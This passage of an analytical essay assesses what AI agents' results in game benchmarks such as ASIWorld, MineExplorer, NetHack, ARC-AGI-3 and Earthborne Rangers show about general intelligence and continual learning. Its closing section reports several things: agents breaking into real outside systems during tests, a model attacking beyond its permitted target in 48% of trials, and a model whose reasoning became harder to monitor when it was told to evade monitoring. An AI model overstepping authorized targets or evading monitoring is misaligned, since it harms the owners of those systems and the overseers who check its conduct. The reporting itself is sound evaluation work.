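The stronger agents in ASIWorld progressed in bursts. They spent long periods reading the guide, trying things out and debugging their scripts, then built the house quickly once a script worked. Gemini 4 Argon finished its house and took only 1,935 actions in the whole run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 13,117, many of them single steps of walking and gathering, and placed one piece of a house. Taking many actions isn't necessarily a bad sign, though, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the most (18,439) and came third.

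Because of these bursts, an agent that is still debugging could look stuck in a short test. The agents also traveled a lot. For most of the successful builders and fighters, traveling made up between a third and a half of their recorded activity.

The agents hardly cooperated. They dealt readily with the game's built-in characters, but only one trade between two agents was completed, in which Gemini 4 Argon gave two pieces of cloth for one piece of wood. Two pairs of agents formed parties, but neither pair entered a dungeon together. ASIWorld is weak evidence about whether models can work together, because its agents had no common goal and couldn't send each other free text. The Gemini agents that killed the dragon could message each other freely, and they shared a goal and a memory.

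The study's main limit is that each model played only once. The top five scores are within four points of one another, and an agent that spends hours on a house has less time for dungeons, so a second run could easily rank the models differently. The choice of harness may also have favoured Anthropic's models, which took the first three places in Anthropic's own software. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, finds that the model's contribution to reliability is hard to separate from the harness's. The finding about unprompted steps is more secure than the ranking because it appears in many of the models, although they all played in the same world.

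### Hidden prerequisites in MineExplorer

*MineExplorer* tests more directly whether an agent can work out a step that nobody has mentioned. The researchers started with 3,382 short Minecraft tasks and used Claude Opus 4.6 to remove any that a newcomer to the game couldn't work out from common sense. They kept the task of mining iron, for instance, but dropped crafting a piston, because nothing in ordinary life suggests the recipe. This left 1,497 tasks.

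They then joined up to four of these tasks into a chain and gave the agent an instruction that left out some of the earlier steps. For example, the agent might have to mine a block without being told to make the right tool first. Walking to something in plain view didn't count as a hidden step. A program checked each step using the state of the game. People reviewed the results and rejected faulty tasks, leaving 813.

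The table shows how often three of the models completed the whole task. The last column shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 would do so if every step in a chain were as easy as a task on its own, calculated by raising its single-step success rate to the power of the number of steps.

| Steps in the task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6, if each step were as easy as a single task |
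|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 74.2% | 40.4% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 28.7% | 10.2% | 60% |
| 3 | 20.7% | 15.2% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 8.4% | 2.6% | 36% |

Success rates fell much faster than they would have if the chance of failure at each step had simply compounded, and the biggest drop came with the second step. The three-minute limit on game time probably wasn't the main reason, because when Claude Opus 4.6 completed a multi-step task, it used an average of 107 of the 1,800 moments at which it could act.

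Longer tasks make an agent visit more places, so poor planning may not explain the whole gap. When people reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's failures, the most common was not finding the way to a target, followed by failing to gather resources. Clumsy execution and misunderstanding the goal each made up about a tenth.

In one failed attempt, the agent had to mine coal and trade it for an iron helmet. It tried to mine the coal after two seconds, didn't get any, walked away and got lost. Its inventory would have shown that it had no coal, but as with the door lock, nothing prompted the agent to check.

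The researchers also varied how many past images Claude Opus 4.6 received. It completed 23% of all tasks with one image, 41% with twenty and 38% with fifty. Some memory of recent events helped, but too much seemed to lower performance.

*MineExplorer* appeared in May 2026, so the newest models would probably score higher. Evidence from outside Minecraft supports the general pattern. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) analyses more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in four domains, and finds that planning and memory errors come to dominate as tasks get longer. An LLM classified the errors, but its judgements agreed well with people's.

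### Finding the way in Mine Odyssey

*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on navigation in 30 real places that players had rebuilt in Minecraft, including the White House, Hagia Sophia and the Titanic. In each of 180 tasks, the agent must visit up to twelve stops in a given order. It sees the game through screenshots, can open a map, and moves by writing commands or short programs. The game keeps running while the model computes, but there are no monsters or hunger.

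| Model | All tasks | Outdoors | Indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 87.2% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.9% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.9% | 51.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7% | 28.0% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.2% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 15.6% | 19.2% | 7.3% |

Navigation is improving quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded indoors nearly twice as often as Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, even though it came sixth in ASIWorld and did not get close to the dragon in the Vals AI run. An agent that can navigate a palace may still manage its items badly.

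The weaker models often failed because they kept searching in the same place. In the White House, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised that a passage was blocked but went back and forth through the nearby rooms for 143 minutes, until it ran out of steps. GPT-6 Astra found a way round the same obstacle in under two and a half minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash spent more than half of its turns in long stays within about one block of the same spot, compared with 2.7% for GPT-6 Astra. During these stays, Gemini was often checking the map or processing screenshots.

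Sometimes one model got further than another because it looked in one more direction. In Hagia Sophia, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 entered the same passage and saw a door at the end. Astra turned right and found a staircase leading up towards the target. Claude Opus 5 walked to the door and then back outside, although the opening to the stairs was visible on its right.

Cao and colleagues tested which kinds of help improved the weaker models' results. Showing the player's position, a small map and distant markers on the screen raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success by 6.1 percentage points and GLM-5.3 Flash's by 4.0. Painting the route on the ground did not help. GLM's success didn't change, and DeepSeek's fell by 2.8 points, a difference of only five tasks that could be chance. These models therefore had trouble following a route as well as choosing one.

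GPT-6 Astra also reused what it worked out. On a staircase in the Plaza Hotel, it tested single movements, combined four movements and turns into a sequence that climbed one level, and then wrote a loop that climbed three more. The same process produced the bursts in ASIWorld, where the scale was much larger.

### Which failures continual learning would repair

These failures come from problems with perception, memory and planning, and from a lack of lasting learning. Continual learning would help with some of these problems much more than others.

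An agent fails at perception when it misreads what is in front of it, as Astra did when it mistook sugar cane for a creeper. Training a model's weights on its own experience could improve perception, and SIMA 2's practice in ASKA suggests that such training can work. But continual learning isn't necessary, because a developer can also release a model with better vision, as the progress from Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 suggests. Written notes are less useful here, since an agent that can't recognise sugar cane won't know when to apply a note about it.

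Keeping images in memory can help an agent. Su and colleagues describe a run in which an agent noted a sheep on a hillside and planned to go back for food. It then enlarged the saved image, saw that the animal was a wolf, and corrected the note. When the researchers removed the saved images from GPT-6 Astra's memory, its progress towards the dragon fell from 16 milestones to 9.7.

In a memory failure, the agent loses something it knew earlier in the same run, such as coordinates that disappear when the harness condenses its input. Better files can fix much of this without changing the weights. How the agent organises them also matters. Astra reached only 9.3 milestones when Su and colleagues replaced the searchable index with a plain chronological log, and 9.0 when it couldn't periodically turn its experience into general notes and plans.

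An agent lacks lasting learning if it solves a problem and has to solve it again the next time. Continual learning would, by definition, fix this failure. ASIWorld can't measure the failure because each agent played only one seven-hour season.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 20 new text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one of them, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The agents played each game five or ten times, with no change to their weights. When Claude Opus 5 kept nothing from earlier games, its score fell by 5 points out of 100 between the early and late games. When its input included the full record of those games, its score rose by 11 points. In a coding harness where it could also keep files and run calculations, its score rose by 21 points.

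The strongest human players reached a higher peak than the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (84 compared with 80), but averaged less over all games (54 compared with 61). A frozen model with a good record of its experience can therefore learn a small set of new rules about as well as a capable person. This result doesn't address Byrnes's objection, which concerns large subjects whose concepts build on one another.

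Su and colleagues also gave new Minecraft agents the scripts that an earlier agent had written, and the new agents needed 30% fewer steps to make an iron shield, 26% fewer to cook meat and 7% fewer to climb out of a hole. But stored lessons can be wrong. In Li and colleagues' gem-making game, one agent tried a combination that failed, then wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

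Planning failures are the hardest for continual learning to fix, because the agent often already has the knowledge it needs. In another of the text games, an agent learned which rooms of a haunted inn were safe for which guests, but it filled them in an order that left a later guest without a safe room. It needed to think further ahead with the rules it knew, and learning more rules wouldn't have helped.

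An agent could in principle learn to plan better from experience, but it would need to find out when a plan had gone wrong. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for agents to write and improve their own skills. Repeated revision improved the skills when the agent got outside feedback, but the skills drifted when it relied only on its own judgement. The methods also worked better on tasks with a clear, repeatable procedure than on open-ended ones.

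This makes omissions like the missing lock especially hard to learn from. A robbery would give the agent a reason to fit a lock next time, but until one happens, it can play many more seasons without finding out that it left anything undone.

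## What a high score shows about general intelligence

If a later agent fits the lock, fills all its equipment slots and scores 100 in ASIWorld, it would be good at ASIWorld. Before calling it generally intelligent, we would also want to know how much it had worked out for itself, how well it would do in a very different world, and whether it could repeat the score.

### Prior knowledge and the NetHack win

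Minecraft is a poor test of what an agent can work out for itself, because people have written so much about the game. Killing the dragon mainly tested whether the Gemini agents could use that knowledge.

Turning knowledge into action is still an achievement. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, values the dungeon game NetHack as a test because a model can explain correctly how to manage its inventory and then manage it badly. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon, carry it back to the top and offer it at an altar on another plane. Death is permanent, and each new game has a new dungeon.

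Kenny had GPT-6 Astra play on a public server, and on 21 September 2026 it won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. As far as he can tell, this was the first recorded win by an LLM agent. Astra wrote its own harness, including helper programs for the tedious parts and files for memory, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. In January he had been convinced that a person would have to build the model a perfect harness by hand.

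Astra could consult reference material during the run, including NetHack's source code. This isn't cheating by the standards of the game, and *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) calls reading the source practically a rite of passage for enthusiasts. But because Astra could look up rules instead of discovering them, its win is the same kind of evidence as the dragon's defeat, though achieved under a harsher rule about death.

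The same model lost its valuables in Minecraft that month and started farming potatoes. NetHack may have suited it better because the game is made of text characters and pauses until the player's next move, while Minecraft's monsters can attack as the player is deciding what to do.

Ryan and colleagues are less impressed by the win. They write that bots and AI agents have only narrowly won NetHack, with lucky seeds (the numbers that fix a game's random events) and beginner-friendly characters. Astra played one of these characters, a dwarven Valkyrie. Their company, Antithesis, is promoting a tool that explores what a program can do, and they report that it finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. The tool can try many lines of play on the same seed, whereas Astra could not take back a move. Still, if a search tool can win that often, winning NetHack can't by itself require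 general intelligence, even though people and AI agents had to tell the tool what to look for.

Changing Minecraft's recipes would separate an agent's prior knowledge from its ability to learn more clearly than a harder game would. Suppose an agent makes an iron pickaxe in 90% of ordinary worlds, but at first in only 40% after experimenters scramble the recipes and switch off the recipe book. The drop alone would be hard to interpret, because an expert human player would also keep trying the old recipes. The useful measurement is how many games the agent needs to return to 90%, compared with people who know the original game equally well.

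Even then, most of what the agent had read would still apply, such as that zombies come out at night and that iron is found underground. A game that nobody has described is a better test of learning.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent that infers such rules by writing programs, 25 of the games are public, 55 are semi-private and run only by the organisers, and 55 are for a competition.

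The organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, designed the games to need only very basic prior knowledge, and people can solve all of them. Before the launch, it tested the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

An agent's score on a game depends on how far it gets and how few actions it takes:

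score = Σ l × min(1.15, (hₗ / aₗ)²) ÷ Σ l

Here *l* is the level number, hₗ is the human baseline for that level and aₗ is the agent's number of actions. The top sum covers the levels the agent completed and the bottom sum covers every level in the game. The score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so fast play on early levels can't make up for missing the later ones.

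In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. An agent that completes the first three in as many actions as people take scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions, each level counts a quarter as much and the score drops to 10%. An agent that completes every level by trial and error therefore scores very little.

This comes close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, with experience measured in actions. But the score does not count computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent can reason between moves for as long as its time limit allows without losing points.

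### Astra's two scores

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every frontier system ARC Prize tested when it launched the benchmark scored below 1%. Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the adapter, the harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning.

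Those two figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize published the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored far higher at the lowest setting than it did at the highest setting without it. Keeping a good record of the game clearly mattered more than thinking longer about each move. (The low setting's poor result in the standard harness, half the score with no reasoning effort at all, is odd, and ARC Prize doesn't explain it.)

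Which score to use depends on the question. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people don't lose their train of thought after every move. OpenAI says its changes match how customers use the model and don't specifically target these games. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, where Astra fell well short.

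With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Once a frontier model works out the rules of a game, it generally needs no more actions than people do. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

However, the baseline is an ordinary player rather than a good one, and counting actions doesn't measure cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Cost doesn't determine whether a system is intelligent, but ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires learning as efficiently as a person does, and Astra is still well behind people on cost.

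In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with symbols for objects and rules, and used it to write plans. One plan was to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2, and then shorten the first to length 1. In a different harness, where it could run code, Astra wrote small libraries for particular games. For a maze with moving guards, it built a route finder, then added combat rules and later a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

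Astra's results bear on Yuan Cao's view that an LLM needs a separate symbolic part to form concepts after training. Astra used text and code to form explicit, revisable rules about games it had never seen. These concepts were small, and Cao has whole new scientific ideas in mind, but his general claim now needs a harder example to support it.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize calls the result a step change and a major milestone, but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the games, it said that solving them wouldn't prove that a system is AGI. The format is narrow, and each game has a definite goal. The rules are deterministic, so a move that worked once will work again in the same position. In most jobs, an action that worked once might not work again, and someone has to decide what the goal is.

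The harness problem also limits what the ranking of models can show. OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, less than a third of Astra's score. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes the same Claude model in a harness that stores each rule it discovers as a small program and withdraws rules that fail. With this harness, the model scored 100 on 23 of the 25 public games and at least 97.6 on the other two, using 43% as many actions as humans.

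That comparison favors the system. In 22 of the games, the agent had already played sessions that didn't count before its scored playthrough, while the human testers were new to the game. Developers can also study the public games in advance. Even so, Claude Opus 5 seems unlikely to be only a third as intelligent as Astra if better record-keeping closes most of the gap.

### Whether the weights have to change

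ARC Prize also runs a competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, where agents play hidden games offline. Each agent gets one graphics processor and nine hours, which is less than ten minutes per game if divided equally among 55 games. In December 2026, a Kaggle system that learned new games only through its context and files scored 75.56%.

This counts against the fourth step of the argument for continual learning, which claims that a model with fixed weights can't learn well enough while it acts. In its simplest form, that claim is wrong because, as in the text games of *Learn2Play Bench*, notes and context were enough for the model to learn as much new knowledge as a small game contains.

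Byrnes's objection about large subjects still applies. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, about seven each. Each level builds on the ones before, so a game requires a little cumulative learning, but in far fewer steps than a course in linear algebra. Developers may also have trained a system's weights on similar games. The system could then have learned during training how to learn games of this kind, without gaining a general ability to learn new subjects.

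The games also don't measure what an agent retains between games. A player who forgot each game before starting the next would lose no points. *Continual-ARC* (2026) is an attempt to measure how an agent gains skills over a long stream of tasks. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 new games for it, and the designers kept 25. The stream includes 15 of these, and the other 10 stay outside it. If an agent did better on those 10 after the stream than before it, that would be evidence that its skills build up across games.

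The designers checked the new games' difficulty with Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi solved 28% of the levels in the new games, the same share as in ARC-AGI-3's public games. In a second comparison, the new games looked somewhat harder.

No person has played the new games. *Continual-ARC* also includes puzzle rules, which it tested on Claude Opus 5.5 instead of people, keeping only those the model could solve at least three-quarters of the time. This makes a large test easier to build, but it would exclude any kind of rule that people could easily learn and Claude Opus 5.5 could not. Such rules are the most important ones to include in a test of general intelligence.

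### Practice at an obscure board game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests agents on Earthborne Rangers, an existing card game about exploring a wilderness that few people have written about. An agent plays the same five-day introduction ten times and can keep notes between playthroughs. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two playthroughs. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play the introduction once.

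Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that the models of the time started at a respectable level but did not improve, and stayed far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. They kept making the same tactical mistake, taking too much fatigue, which is damage that removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and could play for 15 rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 cards a round and played for fewer than eight rounds, compared with about five for random moves.

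The models also explored too little. A player chooses a deck before each game, and the best deck may let them complete twice as many objectives as the worst. Given eight playthroughs that didn't count, a sensible person would try several decks, but some models used one type for nearly all eight.

The finding lasted about three months. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with only two in one of Epoch's experiments, and other frontier models gained two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Frontier models now do better on average than the median human player, and occasionally as well as the best. (The human players were 13 people from the designers' own networks, with very different amounts of experience.)

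The agents' weights stayed fixed throughout, so this is more evidence that notes can support learning. But this kind of learning may be limited. Epoch also tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them in September because the extra games had made little difference. People can take dozens of playthroughs to master the game. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It also thought the agents would have learned more with a better set-up. Epoch agreed that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most these models could learn, but wanted to know how they do without special help.

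GPT-6 Astra's first results showed a different problem with game scores. The model's score jumped because it found a way to exploit one card that lets a player avoid most of the trouble with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had played the card without using it this way. Epoch banned the card in September so that the score would reflect more than whether a model had found "one weird trick".

Banning the trick makes sense for a benchmark, but I would not count its use as evidence against Astra's ability to learn, and the best human player had used it too.

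Much of learning a game is finding strategies that others have overlooked. A high score can therefore come from one discovery, and the player may still be bad at everything that discovery lets it skip.

### From games to paid work

Faldor and colleagues argue that their Minecraft run is relevant beyond the game because complex software and business tasks also require agents to code for long stretches and coordinate with each other. If they are right, models that are good at games should also be good at such work.

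As a rough check, the table uses OpenAI's launch figures for Astra to compare it with Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 and on several tests that are more like real work.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 99.9% | 30.2% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.1% | 73.7% |
| FrontierCode Main (software engineering) | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 70.2% |
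| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 41.4% | 26.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work) | 64.6% | 30.0% |

The two models' scores are enormously far apart on the games, the same in software engineering, and far apart in science. Two models are far too few to establish a correlation, OpenAI chose which tests to publish, and the harness accounts for much of the difference on ARC-AGI-3. But the first row alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the next three. Astra also failed more than half of the professional tasks despite its nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

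Epoch found a similar contrast between models' performance in a game and on its staff's work. In six months, the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a strategy game about building a deck of cards, to winning more than 90% of their games at the basic difficulty. Epoch also gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report both results in *The Epoch Brief* and answer "not yet" to the question of whether AI could do their jobs.

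The game result depends heavily on the difficulty setting. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports a best win rate of about 20% at the hardest difficulty. The Gemini agents beat Minecraft on Easy, and nobody knows how they would have done on Hard.

One likely reason for the gap between games and work is that a game keeps score. ASIWorld counted the pieces of each house, and the agents built enough pieces to meet the count but often forgot the lock. A research article has no such score, so the writer has to notice, without any automatic warning, when a figure is misleading or a paragraph addresses the wrong question.

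Survival games also leave some kinds of ability untested. An agent can beat Minecraft without being able to write well, follow a spoken conversation or handle a real object. It never has to win the trust of someone whose interests differ from its own, or make a decision whose results will take years to appear. Hendrycks and colleagues include writing and hearing among the abilities that make up general intelligence, and beating the game is almost no evidence about either.

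Passing several very different tests would be much better evidence of general intelligence than a perfect score in one. Astra did well in NetHack, Portal, ARC-AGI-3 and research mathematics, all in the same autumn. But it came sixth in ASIWorld, which Claude Opus 5.5 won, even though the two models share first place on Epoch's index of general capabilities. Either ASIWorld measures something that the index misses, or one run per model is too few to rank them, and both could easily be true.

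### How many attempts a claim needs

A single win shows that an agent can succeed, but not how often. An agent with a 10% chance of winning each game of NetHack would win at least once in three attempts 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Astra's near miss on its first attempt suggests that its real chance is higher than 10%, but its record alone can't rule out 10%.

Showing that an agent is reliable takes many more runs. To be 95% confident that the Gemini team beats Minecraft at least nine times out of ten, researchers would need to see it win 29 times in a row, because a team that wins exactly 90% of its games has about a 5% chance of doing that. At 27 hours and $520 a run, this would take 33 days with the runs done one after another, and cost around $15,000. ARC Prize's standard run of Astra cost more than that, so researchers could afford it.

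Counting the best of several attempts at a task raises the score by an amount that depends on why the agent fails. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, solved 55.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 68.7% with four. If its failures had been due to chance and equally likely on every task, four attempts would have raised the score to about 96%. Most of the tasks it failed were therefore ones it probably couldn't do, and more attempts would have helped little.

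Astra solved 88.0% on one attempt and 99.2% within four, so more tries could fix almost all of its failures. This difference is at least as useful for judging an agent as either score. An employer could manage a worker who sometimes needs a second try, but would have to find someone else to do the work if a worker could never do a third of the job.

### From scores to danger

An AI that does poorly in Minecraft can still be capable of serious harm. Astra failed to look after a chest of ender pearls, and Tom's Hardware called it "defeated" after its Minecraft run, but OpenAI rates the same model as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for severe risks. When experts tested it without the safeguards that customers get, it could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in browsers hardened against attack.

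An LLM can be good at hacking and still do badly in a survival game. Hacking mostly involves text and code, which LLMs know best, and the target program usually doesn't change while it is being studied. Attackers can also tolerate failure, since a break-in that works once in four attempts may be enough. A Minecraft player who makes a bad mistake three times out of four loses everything they are carrying. Unreliability therefore hurts a survival score much more than it hinders many kinds of misuse, so a model with a poor score can still have a dangerous ability.

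Strong play doesn't prove that a system is dangerous in general either. Antithesis's search tool wins NetHack within minutes, and Cornelisse's small network with 14 million weights reaches the sixth level of Craftax's dungeons, but neither can do anything outside its game.

The case is different when the player is an LLM, since it also has abilities outside the game. An agent that pursues one goal for 27 hours, recovers from hundreds of deaths and shares what it learns with three other agents has abilities that a long cyberattack would also need. A dragon kill should therefore raise our estimate of what such a team could do if someone used it to attack a real target. But the team would still need the relevant expertise and access, and direct tests of hacking are far better evidence on that than any game.

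A model's ability is also separate from how it tends to behave. Several times in 2026, AI agents got into real outside systems during tests. After one of these break-ins, at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task will go beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did.

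That is encouraging, though OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own model. The company also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when testers asked the model to evade monitoring, which makes good behaviour harder to verify. No score in a survival game could have revealed either finding. Killing the dragon is the player's goal, so doing it does not show whether an agent respects limits.

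Current judgements about safety nevertheless depend heavily on models' limited ability. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training in good behaviour.

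A judgement of that kind has to be revised whenever a system's capabilities grow, and continual learning would let them grow after the judgement is made. Epoch gives this as one reason to test whether AI improves with practice, since a system that learns on the job could pass every test before release and gain a dangerous skill afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5's five extra objectives in Earthborne Rangers are a harmless example, and an evaluator who let it play only twice would have missed them. Tests for dangerous abilities should therefore also give a model time to practise, with its notes and files intact, and then measure it again.
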